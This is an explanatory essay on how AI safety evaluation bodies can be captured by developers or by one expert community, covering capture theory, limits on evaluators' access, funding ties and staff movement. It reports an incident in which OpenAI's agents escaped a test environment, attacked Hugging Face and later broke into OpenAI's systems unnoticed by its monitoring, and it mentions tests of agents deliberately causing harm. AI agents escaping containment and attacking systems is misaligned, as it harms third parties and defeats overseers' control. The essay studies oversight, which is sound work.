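# How to structure AI safety evaluation bodies so that neither developers nor one expert group controls them

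## What is an AI safety evaluation body, and what counts as capturing it?

AI safety evaluation bodies are organisations and panels that examine advanced AI systems from outside the companies that build them. Some test the systems, for example to find out whether a chatbot will help a user plan a cyberattack. Others audit a company's safety practices, or summarise research on AI risks for governments. The companies, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers also test their own systems, but they earn money by releasing them, and outsiders can rarely check what they report.

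An evaluation body helps with that problem only if no interested group controls its judgements. Social scientists call this kind of control "capture". They first studied it in agencies that regulate railways, airlines and banks, and much of what they learned applies to AI, though their definition needs some changes.

### Four kinds of evaluation body

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test new models, in some cases before release, for abilities that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also study how far a model can act without supervision and how easily users can get round its safeguards. The staff wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the science was still too young for such tests to certify a system as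 safe. The institute's results are therefore evidence for decisions that others make. The developer can use them to repair weaknesses, and officials can use them to decide what the government should prepare for.

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, such as writing and repairing software, without human help. Developers cite its research reports when they release a model, and governments and other researchers read them as evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. Commercial firms do similar work under contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators of both kinds usually get access because a developer has invited or hired them.

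An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government designates or licenses to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The authority that grants and can withdraw this status is called the designation body. In California, a state agency grants it under a law of September 2026. An IVO issues a favourable or unfavourable finding, which regulators, courts and companies considering buying the system may act on. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the finding should cover only one version of a system in one defined use, not the developer or brand as a whole.

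The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members write an annual report on what published research shows about the risks and benefits of AI, and governments use the report when they discuss AI policy. Advisory or synthesis panels like this one do not usually test anything themselves.

Someone trying to capture an evaluation body could target different decisions depending on which of these products it makes. A test report depends mostly on which tests are chosen, and a synthesis on which studies are included and how the summary is worded. An IVO's favourable finding can be worth money to the company that receives it, so the choice of IVO also matters.

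### From Stigler to a burden of proof

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries demand. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can profit from that power through cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The public puts up with this because each voter loses little and has little reason to study the matter, while the firms have a great deal at stake and organise.

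Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found stricter limits where the average railway haul was short, which is where trucks competed most directly with trains. This suggests that the railways influenced the limits. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, repeat an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long railway hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have chosen the same limits, because a rule that suits an industry may also suit the public.

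Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, built a stricter definition around this problem. Regulatory capture, for them, is the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it has three things to show:

- what the public interest required, in a form that critics could prove wrong;
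- that policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the best-known evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him to leave the new federal railway commission alone, because such commissions grow friendlier to the railways as they age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

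They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new agency. A weakly captured AI evaluation body may therefore still be well worth keeping, although critics are quick to call evaluation worthless when they find any developer influence on the evaluator.

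Stigler worried about regulation that shuts out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. For an AI evaluator, this would mean easier tests, narrower audits and milder reports. Stigler's worry still applies too. His hypothesis about control of entry covered occupations as well as industries, and he tested it on the licensing of occupations such as beautician and embalmer. AI evaluation is becoming a licensed occupation, and an established group of evaluators would have an interest in licensing criteria that only its own methods can meet.

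The public interest is the hardest part of the definition to specify. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that one could infer it from statutes. This approach is fairly easy to apply to evaluation bodies, since most have a written mandate that critics can compare with their work.

### Capture without bad faith

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak asked how regulators who took no bribes and believed in their work could still side with banks so often before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. His answer was that people more readily adopt the positions of those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those in their social circle. He calls the result cultural capture. He illustrates it with an anecdote from 2010, when the team setting up a new American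 consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's existing government regulator.

Kwak supports the idea with experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, researchers awarded stars to some participants, supposedly for their answers in a trivia quiz but in effect by chance, and the rest offered the starred players more money in a bargaining game. These results show that arbitrary groups and empty status affect behaviour, but not that either influenced any regulator's decision, and Kwak accepts that proof will be impossible in most real cases. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*,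 wrote that the hard part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from plain ideology.

Carpenter and Moss say that even cultural influence counts as capture only if firms deliberately shaped the regulator's outlook. This rule is sensible for accusations against an industry, but it works badly for evaluation bodies, because a community of experts seldom sets out to capture anything. Its members just share training, funders and a sense of which questions are serious. Carpenter and Moss do allow that groups other than industry, such as unions or activists, can capture regulation, and Stigler wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people".

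Capture of an evaluation body is better defined as a lasting shift of its judgements away from its public purpose and towards the interests or assumptions of one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Removing the need to prove intent makes the charge easier to bring, but also easier to abuse against any panel whose conclusions somebody dislikes. A critic should therefore still have to say what the mandate required, show that the body repeatedly departed from it, and connect the departures to the group. A single bad outcome is not enough, because an evaluator who clears a system that later does harm may have been unlucky or just wrong.

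### Money, information and shared outlook

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 mechanisms through which companies can influence AI policy, including pressure on private auditors and standards bodies. The three categories of mechanism that matter most for evaluators are incentives, information and culture.

Money influences evaluators through incentives, such as a panel member's hope of a job with a developer or an evaluation firm's desire for the next contract. The people involved usually know about the incentive, and a register of interests can record it.

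Even an evaluator whom nobody could bribe can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer decides which documents she sees or devised the accepted way of measuring a risk. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, 15 described agenda-setting by industry, meaning that companies steer which problems and measures people discuss. Nine described companies selectively releasing or withholding information. The interviews record what informed people believe about lawmaking and don't measure how often the influence succeeded. Some industry information is also useful, since officials need technical knowledge that companies hold.

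A shared outlook can capture an evaluator without payment or secrecy. One way to distinguish the three forms of capture is to ask which reform would change the evaluator's judgements. If ending the payments would change them, the cause is money. If giving the evaluator full access to information would change them, the cause is missing information. If neither would, the most likely cause is a shared outlook, and disclosure forms and access rights will not help much.

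### Developers, experts and governments

An evaluation body can be captured by the companies whose systems it evaluates (developer capture) or by one professional or intellectual community (expert-group capture). Expert-group capture can happen among honest people, and it counts as capture whether or not the community's members gain financially.

Suppose a health ministry appoints seven people to judge whether new AI models could cause serious harm to the public. None of them owns shares in a developer or has ever worked for one. Six trained in the same two research groups, where everybody worked on biological weapons. The panel carefully tests the first model, finds that it would give a terrorist no useful help with such weapons, and reports no serious risk. The seventh member, a hospital pharmacist, had asked whether the model tells patients to take the wrong doses. Her colleagues thought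 this was a fair question, but nobody had a test for it and the deadline was close. The same thing happens with the next four models. Nobody lied, took money or broke a rule, but the panel tested all five models for only one kind of harm when the ministry had asked about serious harm in general.

The first report alone would be an oversight, but after five, the panel's judgements have settled around what one community knows how to look for. If a developer had instead supplied the list of tests to keep medical errors off it, this would be developer capture through information. The five reports could be word for word the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which had happened.

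A ministry worried about developers' influence might well have built this panel. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. A rule that bars everyone with industry ties excludes much of that pool, and the people who remain may come disproportionately from one outside community. If the ministry then invites developers' engineers to loosen that community's hold, it restores the developer influence it was trying to exclude.

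The two dangers can also bias findings in opposite directions. Developers generally gain when an evaluator reports low risk, while a community that has built its reputation on a particular risk may be too quick to find it. Kwak mentions the US Environmental Protection Agency, which some critics say environmental groups have captured. Other scholars reject the accusation, but it is at least plausible that people who apply to work there already hold strong views on pollution. In the invented case, however, the experts' narrow focus happened to suit any developer whose model gave bad medical advice.

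The government that appoints a body can capture it too, because it chooses the members, pays for the work and writes the mandate. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported a new team focused on criminal misuse of AI, and Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described the change as a move away from bias and free speech and towards cybersecurity and crime. The change shows how easily a minister can redirect a government evaluator, but it isn't evidence of capture, because an elected government may openly decide which questions its own institute should study. Capture would begin if ministers repeatedly got the institute to soften its findings, or to avoid questions that its mandate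 still covered.

### Independence, neutrality and competence

All seven members of the invented panel would pass a conflict-of-interest check. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could influence a member's judgement, whether or not it does. A member with stock options in a developer has a conflict even if she votes against that developer every time. Bias is an actual leaning in a member's judgement, and a member with no stake may still be biased enough to dismiss every warning she reads. Capture concerns the body as a whole, so it depends on how the members' biases combine. Differing biases may cancel out and leave the panel's report sound, but a blind spot shared by all seven will make it unsound even if none of them has a conflict to declare.

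Independence, neutrality and breadth of expertise are also separate qualities. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and other resources. Neutrality concerns how evaluators use that freedom. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators can have values and views about AI, as long as those views don't settle the finding in advance. The biologists on the invented panel were fully independent of developers and approached each model without a preferred verdict, but they lacked breadth because their training had already determined which harms they would look for.

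Competence is the ability to run the right tests and understand the results. An engineer on loan from a developer may be the most competent person on a panel but also the least independent. But an evaluator who lacks competence or equipment will not stay independent for long, because she has to rely on someone else's results. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, along with three joint exercises by national AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute designed new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows no sign that it ran any of the models. Across all the cases, evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access needed to run them achieved at most partial independence.

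## How can developers influence the people who evaluate them?

Evaluators who want to test an unreleased AI system have to ask the company that built it for access. This puts them in a weaker position than lawmakers, who can regulate a company that refuses to talk to them. Yet the best-known study of how AI companies exert influence is about lawmaking. Lobbying and other direct contact with officials came up in 13 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues reported in 2024, second only to agenda-setting. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies steer research agendas or promote particular researchers, whose work then reaches officials. The only remedy Wei and colleagues suggested for company influence on private auditors and standards bodies was funding from outside the industry.

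Besides money, evaluators need developers to provide models, time to test them, documents, permission to publish and staff who will answer questions, and a developer can limit all of these.

### Access and time

METR's first evaluations for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were informal pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but had not formally committed to doing so again. METR's reviews have since become much more regular, but they still depend on the companies' consent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that no law requires outside evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers.

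Developers also decide how long the testing lasts. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, before its release, but got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio tested less than it otherwise would have, and we know this only because evaluators who follow AEF-1 are asked to disclose their working conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

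Short tests favour the developer even if nobody intends it. If a tester discovers on the second day that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, more testing will not undo the discovery. But if she has found nothing after four days, either the model lacks the ability or she hasn't yet found the right way to draw it out. Cutting the time therefore removes more alarming results than reassuring ones. A careful evaluator will say that a failure to find the ability is provisional, but someone who reads only a line in the developer's release notes may not learn that.

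Developers can also influence evaluators through the prospect of future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*) that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she has an interest in defending the laws. But METR had already described much the same pressure in its own work.

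### Who approves what an evaluator publishes

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had signed such an agreement when she left OpenAI. She wrote that she had assumed it did not cover reasonable factual criticism. She added that people kept quiet about AI companies less because of such promises than because of the companies' informal power and ordinary confidentiality agreements, which forbid any criticism based on what somebody saw inside a company.

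METR now routinely works under confidentiality terms. Its policy sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within its own staff, and covers its relationships with developers and its funding as well as technical secrets (METR, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't assume they know about everything METR is doing for a company.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could deliberately cause harm inside those companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report. The companies had no editorial control. This arrangement is reasonable because it lets companies protect confidential information without changing METR's conclusions. However,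 a company could approve only the evidence that reassures people, and readers would then have to take METR's conclusion on trust.

METR and OpenAI tried a stricter version in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined the incident. METR could publish the broad scope and terms of the work whatever happened, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could state at the top of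 the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without an explanation in the text, and it wrote that OpenAI had not.

More troublingly, METR's investigators wrote in a footnote to the same report that their work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their findings, and nothing published since contradicts those findings. But the footnote is rare direct evidence that dependence on developers affects what evaluators write, even when the evaluator took no fee and had good reason to look independent.

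METR has also published criticism of a developer. In May 2026, it concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing made it poor evidence about risk. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access afterward, and METR's *Updates* list reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, published in October and November. This shows that an evaluator can criticize a developer and keep its access, but we can't infer from one company's treatment of one well-known evaluator how developers treat smaller firms that they could replace more easily.

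### Money, computing credits and shares

METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, some money from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This is a large sum for a non-profit evaluator, and it allows METR to refuse a developer's fee without having to close.

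METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Its staff estimated that they spent about $400,000 in OpenAI credits on the Hugging Face investigation, for which they took no payment. That is well under 1% of $71 million, so METR could presumably have paid the bill. But it could not have bought the data, the staff interviews or the unusually high limits on how fast it could run the models elsewhere. METR itself has said, as NPR reported, that free computing and work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Independent funding prevents a developer from influencing an evaluator through salaries, but the developer still controls access to its models, data and staff.

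Other evaluators have direct commercial ties. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would station evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a critical finding could cost it money in a part of its business unrelated to evaluation. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict. Nobody has shown that it has affected Accenture's evaluation work, which has only just begun.

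The earlier dispute over FrontierMath shows how undisclosed funding can cast doubt on a test result. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, published in November 2024 to measure AI progress. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not publicly acknowledge this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

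OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch was holding back another set for independent checks. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its word, but outsiders could not tell how reliable the 25% score was, because they had only an unwritten promise that the model had not been trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch thought that a different selection of problems, or less computing power, might explain the gap. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part, but Epoch would still have needed problems that OpenAI had never seen to check the score.

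An evaluator who used to work for a developer and kept her shares may lose a large part of her savings if her report delays a release. Because the shares belong to her and not to her employer, an organisation can refuse all company money and still have staff with a financial stake in a developer. Rules on conflicts of interest therefore have to cover individuals as well as the organisation's funding.

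### Movement of staff

Barnes moved from a developer to an evaluator, and so did Tom Cunningham, an economist who now appears on METR's staff list. Others have moved in the opposite direction. When Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a widely read paper of July 2025 on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, an evaluator in London. By 2026 both were safety researchers at OpenAI.

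One worry about such moves is that evaluators who hope to work for a developer will avoid offending it. Another is that former colleagues will give each other the benefit of the doubt, which is part of the wider problem of the field's shared outlook. But people who leave a developer are not always friendly to it. Drawing on reporting by Wired, Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Cunningham told colleagues in his parting message that OpenAI's economic research team was turning into the company's propaganda arm. Former employees also know which documents to ask for. These cases show that people move in both directions, but none shows that a job, or the hope of one, changed a finding about an AI system.

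The supply of staff also explains why evaluators can't simply avoid such people. METR has to check increasingly complicated arguments about how developers train their models. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR therefore hires people who might otherwise work for those developers, and has to compete with the developers on pay.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak and Balesni soon became central to a dispute over how developers' staff may talk to evaluators. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

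OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak behind a September article, which described a design used in Astra that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for humans to follow. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three safety researchers who were later fired to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* named the suspected recipient as Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny leaking anything.

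Their accounts of the dismissals differ. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

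OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprinted a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

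The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggested. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but not that contact with an evaluator was part of the case. Its first statement mentioned work involving an evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. It is still unclear whether Korbak and Balesni told outsiders more than they were allowed to. OpenAI has published no evidence that they did, the researchers say they received no written explanation, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

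The episode could weaken evaluation even if OpenAI was right. An outside investigator depends on employees to tell her which data are missing and what the labels in a log mean. If they don't know what counts as helping her and what counts as leaking, the safest course for them is to say little. Wang said on X that she feared staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, The Hans India reported in *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Written rules on what staff may share with a named evaluator would protect them and make a real leak easier to prove.

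Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It had not done so by 22 October, when METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

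### Who chooses the questions

A developer can limit an evaluation by choosing its questions, even when the evaluator has good access, its own funding and freedom to publish. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026, and the engagement covered seven questions, most of them about how the agents behaved. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated, or its plans to prevent a repeat.

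METR had no mandate to check some of the most damaging facts. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, and its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those facts came from OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them.

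On 28 July, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI's offices, METR had published a description of what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder reported that this included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data to find out how often similar incidents had happened there. The terms of the August investigation ruled out that last question. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, since it was still investigating and a narrow inquiry could report sooner. When METR complained of gaps, OpenAI also widened access beyond the two days it had planned on its premises, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them a fuller set of transcripts. The October test then examined OpenAI's monitoring directly. But OpenAI decided each of these steps. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they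 knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

### Security, trade secrets and scarce skills

Developers have serious reasons to limit evaluators' access, since the design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor and a stolen model could help criminals. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that earlier in the year attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense, and that attackers later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR and its security consultants believe that nobody reached sensitive information. Developers' own offices are not entirely secure either, and Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A fair assessment would compare the risk from a few cleared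 evaluators with the risk from the many employees who already know the same secrets.

Confidentiality is a reason to limit who sees information and what they may publish. It doesn't explain why SecureBio had four days with Astra instead of 20, because SecureBio already had the model on the first day. The release date is the more likely reason. Confidentiality also doesn't justify letting a developer control an evaluator's conclusions, since the evaluator can publish a judgement without the confidential details behind it.

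Redactions are easier to defend, and a developer can let an evaluator check them. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers still couldn't see the missing text, but an outside reviewer had assured them that the redactions hid nothing decisive.

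Information that is both a trade secret and evidence about safety is a difficult case. Anthropic's agreement of October 2026 gives METR staff access similar to an employee's, but The Wall Street Journal reported that it excludes the models' internal designs, or architectures, because Anthropic considers the risk of a leak too high. The OpenAI researchers had worried that new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand and control, and an evaluator who can't see the design will struggle to judge whether they were right. A developer could let two or three named people inspect the design on its premises and publish only their conclusion. If it refuses even that, it should not claim that outsiders have checked whether its models can still be monitored.

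The shortage of skilled people is a good reason to let evaluators hire former developer staff, but it does not justify letting those staff keep their shares in the developer. It also counts against short deadlines, because a small team needs more time. Developers also do not hold all the relevant knowledge. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues say in guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health and physical safety as well as cybersecurity. Evaluators can recruit some of these experts, such as psychiatrists, from outside AI developers.

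## Is AI safety evaluation dominated by one group of experts?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs donors and staff, and in AI safety both often come from one small community. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and the staff of leading developers (quoted in Kalkar and colleagues). The two groups follow "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. The researchers fear that this will create an ideological "monoculture", which would weaken scrutiny of the evaluators' own practices and findings.

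The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a whole region if every farmer plants the same crop. Similarly, evaluators who share training and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, which is called correlated error. A second evaluator from the same community may therefore miss the same problem as the first.

### Too much catastrophe or too little extinction?

Critics disagree about what the monoculture gets wrong. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators test too much for catastrophes and too little for everyday harms, such as systems that disabled people can't use or that make work worse for employees. They cite a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which the government would act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an out-of-control AI system posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill would not cover a hiring tool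 that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants.

Their own survey of American legislation partly supports this complaint. Only three of the eight laws and proposals it covers focus explicitly on catastrophic risk. But those three are both federal proposals and the Illinois law, the only enacted one that requires developers to undergo audits. The focus is therefore narrowest in the measures whose audits would matter most to developers.

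It is less clear who narrowed the scope. Kalkar and colleagues blame developers for setting the agenda, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's point that most industry proposals target catastrophic risk. A company that wants a narrow audit and a researcher who fears human extinction could both support the same bill, so the bill's wording doesn't show whose influence prevailed.

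An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has attacked evaluators from the opposite side, arguing in an online essay that they are too close to developers to speak plainly about extinction. The adviser argued that developers should have to prove their research is safe, because leading experts have warned that AI could kill everyone. In the adviser's view, evaluators instead put the burden of proof on the public by letting development continue unless somebody finds a dangerous ability. The adviser also thought that people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.

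The adviser's evidence was a search of evaluators' websites for the word "extinction", which appeared nowhere on the site of Britain's AI Security Institute, once on Apollo Research's and twice on METR's. This is weak evidence, because METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside companies, a large part of what people who fear extinction worry about. The adviser also has an interest in the matter, having suggested donors support ControlAI instead. One reader replied that evaluators had helped get AI laws passed. Another thought lawmakers find it easier to regulate once somebody has worked out the technical details.

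Both complaints could be correct, since evaluators might spend most of their time on catastrophic risks and still avoid saying what their findings imply. But the remedies would change a panel in different ways. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include disability advocates and specialists in the settings where people use AI, while the adviser wants evaluators to stop presuming that development may continue.

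Adan and colleagues describe a geographical form of the same problem. In all three published joint exercises by national AI institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Adan and colleagues distinguish the power to contribute test questions from the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it. If only one small group makes those decisions, an exercise with members from many countries can still rest on that group's idea of harm.

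### Shared donors, offices and friends

The fullest academic account of the community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The paper traces much of AI safety's culture to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often regard AI as a threat to human survival. It describes how web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions together recruit newcomers, teach them which problems matter and reward them for working on those problems. The study shows how a community can keep its outlook stable as it grows, but does not compare the results of tests run by members and outsiders.

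*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist and sharp critic of the forum, found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman made the map with a lot of help from AI and says it is incomplete, so it is better for finding individual ties than for measuring how common they are.

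Evaluators have confirmed some of these ties themselves. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR now has a policy of weighing such conflicts against the skills a project needs.

Evaluators' own rules don't catch all of this. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether anyone on their team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses recent jobs, finished consulting work and job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He writes that METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 question in November 2026 for an assessment of Anthropic,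 although one evaluator was discussing a job there. His source is METR's own disclosures page, so METR did not hide the talks, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed them.

The critics have ties too. Bogen led responsible AI strategy at Meta before she joined CDT, and CDT belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. Amy Winecoff, who worked on the study of epistemic culture, later wrote a report on AI auditing with Bogen. Kalkar and all three co-authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a broader definition of evaluation would presumably bring organisations like theirs more work. These ties don't refute the critics' arguments, but anyone who dismisses METR's findings because of its staff's friendships would have to dismiss much of the criticism too.

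### The appointment of Paul Christiano

These ties became a public dispute in March 2024, when the news site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute, objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. Anonymous sources said that staff had threatened to resign, and that they feared his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

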